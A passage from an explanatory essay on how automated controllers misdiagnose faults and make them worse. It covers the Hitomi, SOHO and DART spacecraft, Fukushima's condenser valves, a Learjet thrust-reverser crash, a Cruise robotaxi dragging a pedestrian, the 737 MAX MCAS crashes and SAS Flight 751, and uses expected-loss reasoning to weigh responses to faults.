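JAXA gives two reasons for the 1-degree rule. It kept out the tracker's occasional bad readings, and the gyroscopes were fairly accurate even without the tracker. The second reason holds only while the bias estimate is good. The 1-degree limit was also fixed, whereas the ratio test allows larger discrepancies as P grows while there are no measurements. A ratio test might have let the tracker back in if P had grown fast enough.

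Hitomi was not turning when the bias estimate went wrong, but after the software subtracted the false bias, the gyroscope data indicated a steady rotation. The controller tried to stop this apparent rotation with the reaction wheels, heavy flywheels inside the satellite that turn it in one direction when they speed up in the other. This made Hitomi actually rotate, at about 22 degrees per hour.

The gap between the estimate and the star tracker grows at the rate of the bias error whatever the satellite does, so the wheels did not widen it. They converted the error in the software's estimate into an error in the satellite's actual orientation, as a comparison one hour later shows.

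| After one hour | Estimated direction | True direction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the wheels had not responded | 21.7° off target | On target | 21.7° |
| With the wheels responding | On target | 21.7° off target | 21.7° |

The response also hid the fault, because any check that used the estimate would have found Hitomi pointing where it should. Spaceflight Now called the gyroscope unit faulty in April 2016, but JAXA later concluded that a gyroscope fault was very unlikely. The gyroscopes were probably measuring the rotation correctly, and the error came from what the software subtracted from their readings.

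### From wheels to thrusters

A satellite's wheels also absorb small outside pushes, such as the slightly uneven pull of gravity along its length. This adds momentum to the wheels, which must be removed. Hitomi did this with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. The software needed the satellite's correct orientation to use them properly, but the orientation it had was wrong, so the momentum built up. At the last contact before the break-up, between 9:52 and 10:04 a.m., it had reached 112 newton metre seconds, against a limit of 120.

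The wheels probably passed the limit a few minutes later. According to JAXA, the control system treated this as a wheel-control fault and switched to the thrusters. That was a second misdiagnosis, because the wheels had carried out their commands correctly. Hitomi also had a safe mode that used the wheels, but a momentum alarm sent it almost directly to the more powerful thrusters.

Hitomi still had a fair chance of surviving. The thruster mode switched to a backup computer and backup gyroscopes, which should have cleared the false bias. It also used a separate sensor to search for the Sun. The satellite was turning at only 0.006 degrees per second, so slowly that the thrusters did not need to stop the rotation before the search began.

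But the thruster settings were wrong. Controllers had uploaded new ones on 28 February, after Hitomi extended a long boom that changed how its mass was distributed. An operator at a support company had to copy numbers from one program into another and make the negative ones positive. The operator was doing the job for the first time and did not know to change the signs. The programs were developers' tools without a manual, and nobody tested the new settings on the simulator.

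Commands to turn the satellite in the positive direction still worked, but commands to turn it in the negative direction now also pushed it in the positive direction. Once Hitomi was spinning that way, each attempt to slow it down made it spin faster, as with the gas valve whose loop was reversed. JAXA calculates that the boom would fail at 90 to 125 degrees per second and the solar panels at about 150, depending on the axis. Even 90 degrees per second is roughly 15,000 times the rotation speed the wheels had caused. Hitomi broke up at about 10:37, half an hour after the switch to thrusters.

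With the false bias alone, Hitomi would probably have lost power and observing time. The bad thruster settings had been on board for four weeks and could have destroyed the satellite the first time it entered the mode that used them, whatever the reason. The misdiagnosis put it into that mode, and the switch to thrusters, a stronger actuator, turned a slow drift into a violent spin.

### The sun sensor and the observing time

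Hitomi carried a sun sensor that could have exposed the error. The side of the satellite that should face the Sun normally stays within 30 degrees of it, but by the last contact that side was about 123 degrees away. Although the sensor did not depend on the filter, the designers had left it out of the fault-detection system. That system calculated the Sun's direction from the filter's estimate, which indicated no problem.

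The sensor measured accurately only within 20 degrees, but a good observation could put the Sun 25 degrees off. This could trigger an unnecessary safe mode and interrupt the astronomers' work, so the project asked for the estimate instead. JAXA found the same priority on observing elsewhere in the design. The requirements described good observing conditions in detail but included few demands for safety. The high gain after each manoeuvre, which let the bias estimate jump, also saved observing time. Reviewers had noticed the jump during development, but the project kept the setting, although not everyone on the committee agreed.

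A sun sensor with a wider view would have avoided the trade-off. With an alarm set at 30 degrees, even a satellite that started at the far edge of its permitted range would have triggered it within 60 degrees of rotation, or two hours and 46 minutes. The alarm would have come by shortly before 7 a.m., more than three and a half hours before the break-up. According to JAXA, it could have started a recovery with the wheels, which would have reset the bias estimate and let the electromagnets work normally.

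It was reasonable to want to avoid false alarms, because Hitomi's star trackers had had problems 19 times in the weeks before the accident, and a very sensitive alarm might have kept interrupting the mission. But those problems were also a warning, because the high gain after a manoeuvre was safe only if the tracker kept working long enough to bring the bias estimate down.

The designers had also considered an automatic alarm for rejected tracker data but left the job to people on the ground. The satellite transmitted a count of missed updates, but the project never properly told its controllers how to respond to it. On 17 March, the controllers also stopped monitoring data from passes over foreign ground stations. At 5:49 a.m. on the day of the accident, nearly five hours before the break-up, one of these stations received data showing low power and odd temperatures. Scientific American's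 *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* reports that controllers overlooked a warning about the rejected star data. Hitomi's successor, XRISM, has a sun sensor with a wider view and three star trackers instead of two, according to *Status of x-ray imaging and spectroscopy mission (XRISM)*.

### Two gyroscopes that disagreed

In June 1998, human controllers rejected correct evidence from SOHO, a spacecraft that ESA and NASA operate to study the Sun. SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll. It used Gyro A to steer in its emergency mode and Gyro B to warn of excessive roll. Controllers had stopped Gyro A to prolong its life, but the command sequence they used lacked the instruction to restart it in an emergency.

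According to the joint investigation report, NASA/ESA (1998), a wrong setting made Gyro B read 20 times the true roll rate on the evening of 24 June, US Eastern time, and SOHO entered emergency mode. Controllers corrected the setting but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped. As they began the recovery, the onboard computer started taking its roll readings from Gyro A.

Gyro A had stopped, so it read zero. The computer still subtracted the gyro's usual bias, about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second, and the result looked like a slow, steady roll. Over 15 minutes this adds up to about 0.15 degrees, and the thrusters fired to remove it. The spacecraft began to roll, but Gyro A's reading stayed at zero, so the thrusters kept firing. The gas valve with the dead sensor had the same fault. Within 44 seconds the spacecraft was rolling fast enough for Gyro B to trigger the emergency mode again.

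Gyro B was now correct, but its readings disagreed with Gyro A's, and an engineer and a manager quickly concluded that Gyro B had failed. Controllers switched it off and tried again. The thrusters resumed firing, and the roll alarm could no longer stop them. At 12:38 a.m. SOHO's pointing error passed 5 degrees and the emergency mode took over for the third time, but this mode also relied on Gyro A, which was not spinning, and could not steady the spacecraft. Contact ended five minutes later.

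When two instruments disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Gyro B may have seemed the likelier source of the error because it had been set incorrectly a few hours earlier. But Gyro A had kept reading zero while thrusters were firing to change the roll, which was evidence that its reading was wrong. NASA/ESA found that the team had more than five hours in which checking whether Gyro A was spinning would have prevented the loss. The team had time for that check because the emergency mode could keep a correctly configured spacecraft safe for at least 48 hours.

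All of SOHO's instruments were working again by 3 December, although the spacecraft had lost its spare roll gyroscopes, according to the SOHO Re-Certification Board's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998). ESA's *SOHO in safe mode* (1998) records that Gyro B, the last roll gyroscope, failed on 21 December. The engineers had been wrong to think it had failed in June, but their diagnosis was plausible.

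### A reset that brought the error back

A designer might respond to Hitomi by reversing its rule, so that when the estimate and the sensors disagree widely, the software discards the estimate and starts again from the sensors. NASA's DART spacecraft had such a rule. The $110 million mission was supposed to approach another satellite, MUBLCOM, in April 2005 without human help, and the spacecraft could not receive commands from the ground.

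NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains how the reset failed. When the estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded its estimates of position and speed and restarted them using measurements from the main GPS receiver. But the receiver's velocity measurement was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, and each reset put that error into the new estimates. The estimated position then drifted away from the measured one until it triggered another reset. The resets occurred about every three minutes throughout the mission.

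The gain decided whether the cycle could end. Suppose that the velocity error stays at 0.6 metres per second and the filter corrects the position once a second. The error adds 0.6 metres each second, and the correction removes a fraction K of the gap. The two balance when the gap is 0.6/K metres. With a gain of 0.1 the gap settles at 6 metres. With a gain of 0.01 it heads for 60 metres, and if the software resets at 50 metres, it gets there in about three minutes and starts again. (The gains and the 50-metre limit are invented.)

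DART's engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch, which gave the measurements too little weight, and schedule pressure kept them from testing the change properly. NASA found that the original, higher gain would have broken the cycle. The team had also known about the fault in the receiver without installing the fix, and its simulator assumed a perfect velocity reading. Most of the team believed that the software did not use that reading at all. (NASA's clean record for extended Kalman filters may still stand, because its summary doesn't specify what type of estimator DART used.)

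The thrusters kept correcting for the false position and used far more fuel than planned. The mission ended after less than 11 of its intended 24 hours. Before that, DART could start using accurate distance measurements from its video sensor only if it passed through an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius. It missed the sphere by less than two metres, so the video sensor supplied only the direction to MUBLCOM. The accurate direction helped line DART up with its target.

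DART then flew into MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation data showed it 130 metres away and moving backwards. The collision-avoidance software had activated 83 seconds earlier, but it relied on the same data for position and speed. Both spacecraft survived the impact.

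## When built-in rules name the wrong fault

DART's software recalculated the spacecraft's position continuously, so its error could take any value. Many controllers handle faults more simply. Their designers list the faults they expect, along with the pattern of signals each would produce and a set response. A protective relay on a power line, for instance, disconnects the line when the current and voltage look like those of a short circuit.

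A built-in list of faults and responses works quickly, engineers can test every entry, and investigators can later work out exactly why the system acted. But the controller can only choose among faults that someone thought of, and if two faults produce the same signals, it responds to both in the same way.

A fail-safe default is the simplest kind of built-in rule, because it is triggered by just a missing signal. The designer decides what fault that signal loss indicates, perhaps decades before the event. For example, an engineer may design a valve to open when it loses its command signal, as the valves at Milpitas may have done before the San Bruno explosion. The engineer chooses the default by judging which mistake would be less harmful, which may mean designing the valve to respond to a fault that probably isn't there.

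### Weighing each fault by its cost

The obvious way to fill in the list is to give each pattern the response that suits the likeliest fault. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a better rule, which is to choose the response with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss of a response = sum, over all the possible faults, of (probability of the fault × loss if the controller responds to it in this way)

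The probabilities are those that apply once the signals have arrived.

Take a driverless car that has just hit something and stopped. Suppose its signals fit a scrape along the side, with a probability of 95%, or a person under the car, with a probability of 5%. The car can pull over to the kerb or stay where it is. Pulling over is harmless after a scrape but may kill a person under the car. Staying put blocks the lane and risks another collision, which the designers count as a loss of 10, against 1,000 for dragging a person. (The numbers are invented and cover only the harm that the response adds.)

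| Response | Loss after a scrape (95%) | Loss with a person under the car (5%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |

Pulling over is right 95 times in 100, but its expected loss is more than five times as high as that of the alternative. It is the better choice only if the probability that a person is under the car is below about 1% (10 divided by 1,010). A long record of correct responses is therefore poor evidence that a default is good.

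Designers rarely know such numbers well, and many people would object to measuring a trapped pedestrian and a blocked lane on one scale. But the choice in this example doesn't require very precise numbers. If the designers replaced the 1,000 with 200, staying put would still be slightly better.

### A condenser with a dead leak detector

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded its generators and switchboards. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam from the reactor passes through pipes in a tank of water, condenses and flows back by natural circulation. According to the American Nuclear Society, such a tank needs refilling after about eight hours.

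The condenser's pipes ran outside the containment, the sealed structure that holds in radioactive material, so a broken pipe could let material from the reactor escape. A battery-powered circuit detected such breaks and signalled the valves on the pipes to close. If the circuit lost power, the valves received the same signal.

The designers had a reasonable case for closing the valves when the detector loses power, because a detector without power can't detect a break. Suppose the pipe is broken in only 1% of such cases. Suppose also that leaving the valves open on a broken pipe does 1,000 units of harm, while closing them on an intact pipe does only 1, because the reactor has other cooling systems. The expected harm is about 1 unit for closing the valves and 10 for leaving them open, so the valves should close even though the pipe is almost certainly intact.

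This calculation is weak because it assumes that other cooling would be available. The Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017) includes an interview with the plant's owner, TEPCO, which had never planned for losing all power, including batteries. Japanese regulators had asked only that plants withstand a 30-minute loss of power. The flood that disabled the detector also disabled the other cooling systems. If closing the valves on an intact pipe then also causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from closing them rises from about 1 to 990.

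Whether the default made the accident worse is harder to establish. The condenser had two sets of pipes, A and B, with four valves on each. Electric motors moved the valves, so the fail-safe default needed electricity to work. If a motor lost power before the signal arrived, its valve stayed where it was. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) reconstructs most of the valve positions from recorded data and a site inspection.

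| Valves | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4, inside the containment, on alternating current | Uncertain | Very probably stayed open |
| 2, outside the containment, on battery power | The signal closed it | The signal closed it |
| 3, outside the containment, on battery power | An operator had already closed it | An operator had already closed it |

Two official inquiries had disagreed about the signal. The government's inquiry concluded that the detector lost power first and that the valves then began to close. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called this impossible for the valves inside the containment. Their motors used alternating current, which also charged the batteries, so the detector should have had power whenever the motors did. The Nuclear Regulation Authority found that the detector could still have lost power first, because one panel that supplied it was in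 a basement room that flooded, while other panels were in a room that stayed dry. It could not confirm that events happened in that order.

The Science Council of Japan estimates that if the valves had stayed in position, the condenser would have run for about eight hours and delayed the meltdown. But according to the Council's own appendix, the condenser had been cooling the reactor too fast, so an operator was switching it on and off by hand, and last closed valve 3A at 15:34, about three minutes before the power failed. If every valve had stayed in position, 3A would have stayed closed and the condenser would have remained off.

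The signal may have done its harm later. Some battery power returned, and at 18:18 an operator opened valves 2A and 3A, but the condenser apparently did little. The government's inquiry attributed this to valves 1A and 4A, which it believed the signal had almost closed. The parliamentary commission thought that hydrogen from the damaged core had blocked the condenser's narrow tubes, which would have happened whatever the valves' positions. Staff had noticed abnormal radiation by about 17:50, so some of the fuel may already have been above the water. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the design "fail-dangerous" in this situation. That describes the logic fairly, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the closing valves added to the harm.

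The missing information probably mattered more. The indicator lamps had gone out when the batteries failed. Until about 23:50, some eight hours after the tsunami, staff in the site's emergency building assumed that the condenser was working. The Science Council believes that they could have prepared sooner to cool the reactor with a fire engine if they had known it was not.

Unit 2 had a steam-driven cooling pump whose valves were designed to stay in position when the power failed. It ran for about 70 hours, so this default seems to have worked better, though partly by luck. The pump had stopped automatically at 15:28 because the reactor's water level was high, and an operator restarted it at 15:39, two minutes before the power failed. If the flood had come three minutes sooner, the same default would have kept the pump off.

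### Reverse thrust that became forward thrust

The Learjet 60 that crashed in South Carolina in 2008 had thrust reversers, which were doors at the back of each engine that opened to direct the exhaust forwards and slow the plane. They stayed open only while switches on the landing gear detected the plane's weight on its wheels. If that signal disappeared, or almost anything else in the system went wrong, the doors closed, a default that suited an aircraft in flight.

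NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010) sets out the designers' reasons. A reverser that opens in flight can make the plane hard to control. The pilots would have to work out which engine was at fault, and in numerous accidents pilots have shut down the wrong one. Closing the doors by mistake on the ground seemed much less serious, because the wheel brakes provide most of the stopping power and the US aviation regulator allowed operators to fly for up to ten days with the reversers out of action.

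The default was therefore sensible for the doors, but it also affected the engines. Each engine's forward and reverse thrust levers shared one position sensor. The engine computers converted the lever's angle into power using one schedule for forward thrust and another for reverse. When the doors closed and the signal indicated flight, the computers switched to the forward schedule. The levers were still at full reverse, an angle that corresponded to nearly take-off power on the forward schedule.

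The plane carried no flight data recorder, so the NTSB reconstructed the sequence from cockpit sounds, debris and tests on another Learjet. About two seconds after the captain said "full out", probably referring to the reversers, a warning tone marked the change to flight mode. The plane was then about 2,500 feet from the end of the runway, moving at about 123 knots, and it began to accelerate. No warning light came on, and the only clue in the cockpit was that the reverser lights had gone out. To reduce the power, the pilots had to return the reverse levers to their stowed position just when they most wanted reverse thrust. The first officer said "shut 'em off" about seven seconds after the tone. The plane was still moving at roughly 100 knots or more when it left the safety area beyond the runway.

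The NTSB couldn't determine whether the plane would have stopped without the forward thrust, because the burst tyres had also damaged the brakes. It named the probable cause as the badly under-inflated tyres and the captain's decision to abandon the take-off too late. The reverser design was a contributing factor that made the crash more severe. Like the flood at Fukushima, the burst tyres both triggered the default and made a wrong response more dangerous, because the pilots needed reverse thrust more when the brakes were damaged.

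Learjet had already tried to correct the rule. In 2001 a Learjet 60 hit deer while landing in Alabama, and the collision damaged a landing-gear switch. The reversers closed, the engines gave forward thrust and the plane ran off the runway. Learjet then added wheel speed as a second sign that the plane was on the ground. To keep the reversers from opening in flight, the designers made the system use wheel speed only after the plane had been in flight mode for at least two minutes. That works for a landing, but a plane that abandons its take-off hasn't yet flown, so the system ignored its wheel speed. The plane that crashed in 2008 had this modification.

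An earlier incident could have revealed the gap. In 1998 a Learjet 60 burst two tyres during take-off near Washington, its reversers closed when the pilot tried to stop, and it ran off the side of the runway. The pilot reported this to a NASA safety database. The NTSB criticised Learjet and the regulator for a safety analysis that had not covered forward thrust during an abandoned take-off.

### A frontal collision classified as a side impact

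On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath. Then it started to pull over.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule that produced this response. After a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying still based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

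*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) builds a timeline from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The software last identified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. She was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The software diagnosed the impact partly from the poor tracking data of those last moments. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then began to move again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The investigators found no failed hardware or software.

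A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance, so Cruise designed the pullover manoeuvre to reduce danger and disruption. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded robotaxis blocked traffic may also have influenced the design. The industry calls the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

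Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Once a collision has happened, though, the right response depends on the probability that a person is under the car, given what the sensors have just detected, rather than on how rare such collisions are per mile. The car had tracked a pedestrian nearby and then lost her. It had braked because the object ahead might be a person, and its left camera showed her lower legs throughout. If that evidence had raised the probability to only 2%, staying put would still have been the better choice, given the losses in the earlier example.

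Another rule eventually stopped the car. The trapped woman's body made a front wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's ability to move. It slowed the car gradually to a stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact. The software had again failed to recognize that a person was under the car, but this time its response was right. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

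Both vehicles would still have injured the woman if the car had stayed where it first stopped, but Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and developed an update that would have kept the car still.

### A fault that is not on the list

Cruise's report gives frontal and side impacts as examples of what the software distinguished, but doesn't mention a category for a person under the car. The expected-loss rule can't make up for a missing category. The probabilities of the listed faults must add up to 1, so any other fault gets a probability of zero and adds nothing to the expected loss, however much harm it would do.

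The calculation can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Suppose a car's list of possible accidents contains only side scrapes and head-on collisions with other cars, and that the two are equally common. The sensors then produce a pattern of signals that occurs in one scrape in 1,000 and one head-on collision in 100,000. The software will calculate a 99% probability that this was a scrape.

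Suppose the missing fault, a person under the car, occurs in one collision in 100 and produces the odd pattern half the time. Among a million collisions, the pattern then appears in 5,000 with a person under the car, 495 scrapes and about 5 head-on collisions. Given the pattern, the probability of a person under the car is about 91%, and the probability of a scrape falls from 99% to 9%.

In the first calculation, even the best match on the list would produce such signals only once in 1,000 times, a warning that the real fault may not be listed. Comparing the listed faults only with one another hides how poor the best match is. A designer can therefore also set a minimum fit, and if no listed fault meets it, the software treats the fault as unlisted. Some real scrapes will fail that test, and the car will then block a lane unnecessarily.

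The designer must still choose a response for "none of these", without knowing the probabilities or the losses. This is easiest when one action is tolerable in nearly every situation, as staying put usually is for a car that has already stopped. The Learjet's reverser doors had no position like that, because open doors were useful on the runway and dangerous in the air. The engines did have a safer setting, which was idle. US certification rules already required a way to limit forward thrust to idle after a reverser malfunction, and the NTSB concluded that with idle thrust the plane would have left the runway at a lower speed.

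## When the controller repeats a correction that is doing harm

The Learjet's engine computers switched to forward thrust once and stayed there. Many other controllers act, read the sensor again and repeat the action if the error remains. As with the gas valve that had a dead sensor, the reading doesn't show whether the last correction was too weak or wrong, so the controller repeats it in either case.

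Repeating a correction that hasn't yet worked is usually the right response. On a very cold night, a furnace may run for an hour before the temperature reading rises, and a thermostat that shut it off after ten minutes would be useless. Software that resends a failed request is built on the same assumption, that another try will help.

### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the aircraft's two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic function pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

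A wing stalls when the angle between it and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The air stops following the wing's upper surface and the lift drops. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. On the 737 MAX, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) lowered the nose automatically when the angle of attack was high. It was active only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

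MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with a switch on the control wheel so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant pull on the control column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface hinged behind the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevator can't counteract it.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, it used the left one, which an engineer had fitted the day before. That sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, attributes the error to a miscalibration during an earlier repair. The reading stayed high even when the nose was low. At one point the left sensor read 18 degrees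 and the right one −3.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how MCAS stopped and restarted. If the angle of attack fell below a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back to where it had been and was ready to activate again. A pilot could also stop or reverse a command at any time with the trim switch. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, however briefly it had been pressed, MCAS reset, and it issued a new command if the angle still read high.

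The designers had assumed that pilots who used the switch would bring the aircraft fully back into trim, so that each new command would start from a normal position. They took a press of the switch to mean that the event was over, but a pilot may reverse an automatic action because it is wrong. A continuously high reading would have produced only one command if nobody had touched the switch, but the pilots' attempts to undo that command allowed MCAS to repeat it.

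On other 737s, pulling the column back interrupts automatic nose-down trim. MCAS had to be able to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling, so the designers also disabled this older safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

### Twenty-six commands

MCAS first acted at 6:22 a.m. local time, when the flaps were fully in. It moved the trim from 6.1 units to 3.8 in about ten seconds. (A unit is about one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down.) The crew put the flaps out again, which disabled MCAS for nearly three minutes. The flaps were back in at 6:25:27. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots between then and the end of the recording, six and a half minutes later.

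For most of that time the pilots kept up with MCAS. They interrupted most of its commands early, and after each correction the trim stood between 4.5 and 6.3 units. The durations in KNKT's log add up to about 95 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS and about 125 seconds of nose-up trim by the pilots. The pilots needed the extra time because, with the flaps retracted, their switch moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did, at roughly 0.2 units a second compared with 0.25, judging from the log.

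At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The trim was at 5.4 units when the next command began. Most of the first officer's corrections were much shorter than the captain's.

| Start of command | Length of command | Lowest trim in the log | First officer's pull on the column | First officer's nose-up trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | Not given | 1 second |
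| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds | 5 seconds, in two presses |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

Certification rules allow test manoeuvres to require a pull of no more than 75 pounds, and only briefly and with both hands. By 6:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. Another command began at 6:31:53 and the recording stopped a second later. All 189 people on board died.

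A short calculation shows how much the length of each correction matters. With the two rates from the log, the trim lost in one cycle is:

0.25 × (seconds of MCAS) − 0.2 × (seconds of correction)

Suppose every command lasts 8 seconds and so removes 2 units of trim. The pilot needs 10 seconds on the switch to restore them. A pilot who presses for the same 8 seconds still loses 0.4 units each cycle. Starting from 5.4 units, the trim falls to 1.4 after ten cycles, which take three and a half minutes including the five-second pauses. If the pilot presses for only 2 seconds, the net loss is 1.6 units per cycle, and the trim reaches 0.6 after three cycles, or 45 seconds. On Lion Air 610, the rapid descent began at about 1.5 units.

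The losses add up because, according to the FAA, each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its position. A command that began at 3.5 units moved it as far as one that began at 5.4.

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the night before with the same faulty sensor. MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down until, at about 10,000 feet, the crew apparently cut the power to the trim motor. They later restored it, the automatic trimming resumed, and they cut it again. For the rest of the flight they moved the stabiliser with a hand wheel. A stall warning shook the left column throughout, but they landed safely. The false reading was present on both flights, but on this one the aircraft was controllable once the repeated commands stopped having any effect.

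Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its tracking data resembled that of the Lion Air flight, and wreckage indicated that the aircraft had been in a configuration that allowed MCAS to act. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the crash. It later concluded that in both accidents false data from a single sensor had activated MCAS. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS could issue only one command for each high reading.

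### A hazard assessment that started from normal trim

Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS commands years earlier. In late 2012 it used a full-motion simulator to examine a command that ran to MCAS's limit, then 0.6 degrees, and a three-second trim runaway. It rated both hazards "Major", above "Minor" but below the two most serious grades.

In March 2016 Boeing decided that MCAS should also improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. It raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original figure, and set the high-speed limit at 0.65 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included ten aviation authorities, describes this in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. The panel asks whether poor communication helps explain why nobody dealt with the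 possible side effects of adapting software written for high-speed turns.

Boeing reassessed the hazard through engineering analysis and simulator sessions with pilots, and kept the rating at "Major". It rated a full command at low speed only "Minor". The high-speed case was more severe, and its limit had hardly changed.

This reasoning is sound for a single command that starts from a trimmed aircraft, as both original cases did. After a partial correction, the second command starts with the aircraft already out of trim. Two full commands at low speed with no correction between them add up to 5 degrees, twice the limit Boeing had assessed. The trim on Lion Air 610 was at only 5.4 units before the final minute.

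Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for one. But MCAS stopped whenever a pilot pressed the switch and paused for five seconds after the pilot let go, which probably made the fault look less like a runaway. In the simulator, Boeing had moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the sensor fault, so the pilots also had none of the false warnings that a bad sensor sets off. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes KNKT's finding that the assumptions about how crews would respond, "coupled with the repetitive MCAS activations", proved inconsistent with the "Major" rating.

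Whether the design also broke the certification rules is disputed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing and the FAA have suggested that it complied. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned commentary on a US Senate committee's website, argues that it did not. It cites a rule that an aircraft must be able to fly and land safely after any single failure in its flight controls, without exceptional skill or strength from the pilots. The first officer's 93-pound pull supports this argument. The safe landing the night before counts against it only slightly, because that crew succeeded by shutting off the electric trim altogether.

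### More power for a surging engine

MCAS acted in separate bursts, but on SAS Flight 751 in 1991, an automatic function pushed in the wrong direction almost continuously. Like MCAS, it overrode a pilot's correction.

The aircraft, an MD-81 with two tail-mounted engines, took off from Stockholm on 27 December with clear ice on its wings. SHK's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), the final report of Sweden's accident investigation board, describes how the ice broke off at lift-off, entered both engines and damaged their fan blades. About 25 seconds into the flight, the right engine began to surge. An engine surges when its compressor can no longer push air into the combustion section against the pressure there, and the flow abruptly reverses. Surging puts great strain on an engine, but it normally stops if the pilot reduces power enough.

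The MD-81 had a function, later named Automatic Thrust Restoration, that increased thrust from the remaining engine if the other failed soon after take-off. It was needed because some airlines reduce thrust at that stage to limit noise on the ground. SAS didn't use this noise procedure, and nobody at the airline knew that the function existed, although the manuals described it.

The function activated when the engines differed by at least 0.25 in pressure ratio, a measure of thrust, and by at least 7% in fan speed. The first surge produced differences of 0.286 and 19.4%. One second later, the automatic throttle changed to the higher thrust setting that pilots use when they abandon a landing. The automatic throttle always moved both throttle levers together, so the surging right engine would get more power too. This would have made little difference if that engine had really stopped. The FAA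 had approved the function without foreseeing that a surge could trigger it.

The throttles then had to advance until one engine reached a target pressure ratio, and the target rose as the aircraft climbed. The damaged fans produced less pressure than healthy ones, so the engines needed more throttle to reach the target. The extra throttle intensified the surging. The captain pulled the right lever back slightly, from about 72% of its travel to 68%. Twenty-six seconds later, the automatic throttle had moved it to 96%.

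The left engine started surging 39 seconds after the right one, when the left lever was at 89%. The right engine broke up 51 seconds after its first surge, and the left engine failed two seconds later. Another automatic function had probably just added fuel to both engines, which may have hastened the second failure. The pilots glided the aircraft to a field, where it broke into three pieces. All 129 people on board survived.

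SHK concludes that the left engine would probably not have surged at all if its thrust had stayed where it was. With the right engine throttled back far enough as well, both would probably have survived and the aircraft could have returned to Stockholm. The automation therefore very likely turned a problem in one engine into the loss of two. It was still not the main cause. SHK blames the airline's inadequate routines for removing ice, and lists the thrust function as a contributing factor along with the pilots' lack of training in surges. (The NTSB disputed that last point, arguing that the crew had recognised the surge and should have reduced power further.)

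### The missing test

MCAS moved the stabiliser to reduce the angle of attack, and the thrust function advanced the throttles so that a working engine could make up for a failed one. Neither function tested whether its action had produced the expected effect.

On SAS 751, the throttles kept advancing even though evidence against the diagnosis appeared within seconds. The right engine's pressure ratio repeatedly dropped to about 1.67 and returned to about 1.9, and an engine that has stopped doesn't recover on its own.

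Checking only whether the left sensor's reading fell after MCAS pushed the nose down would not have revealed the fault. The sensor was wrong by a constant amount, so its reading still fell whenever the nose went down. A better test is whether the reading stopped being high, as it should have if the aircraft had really been close to a stall.

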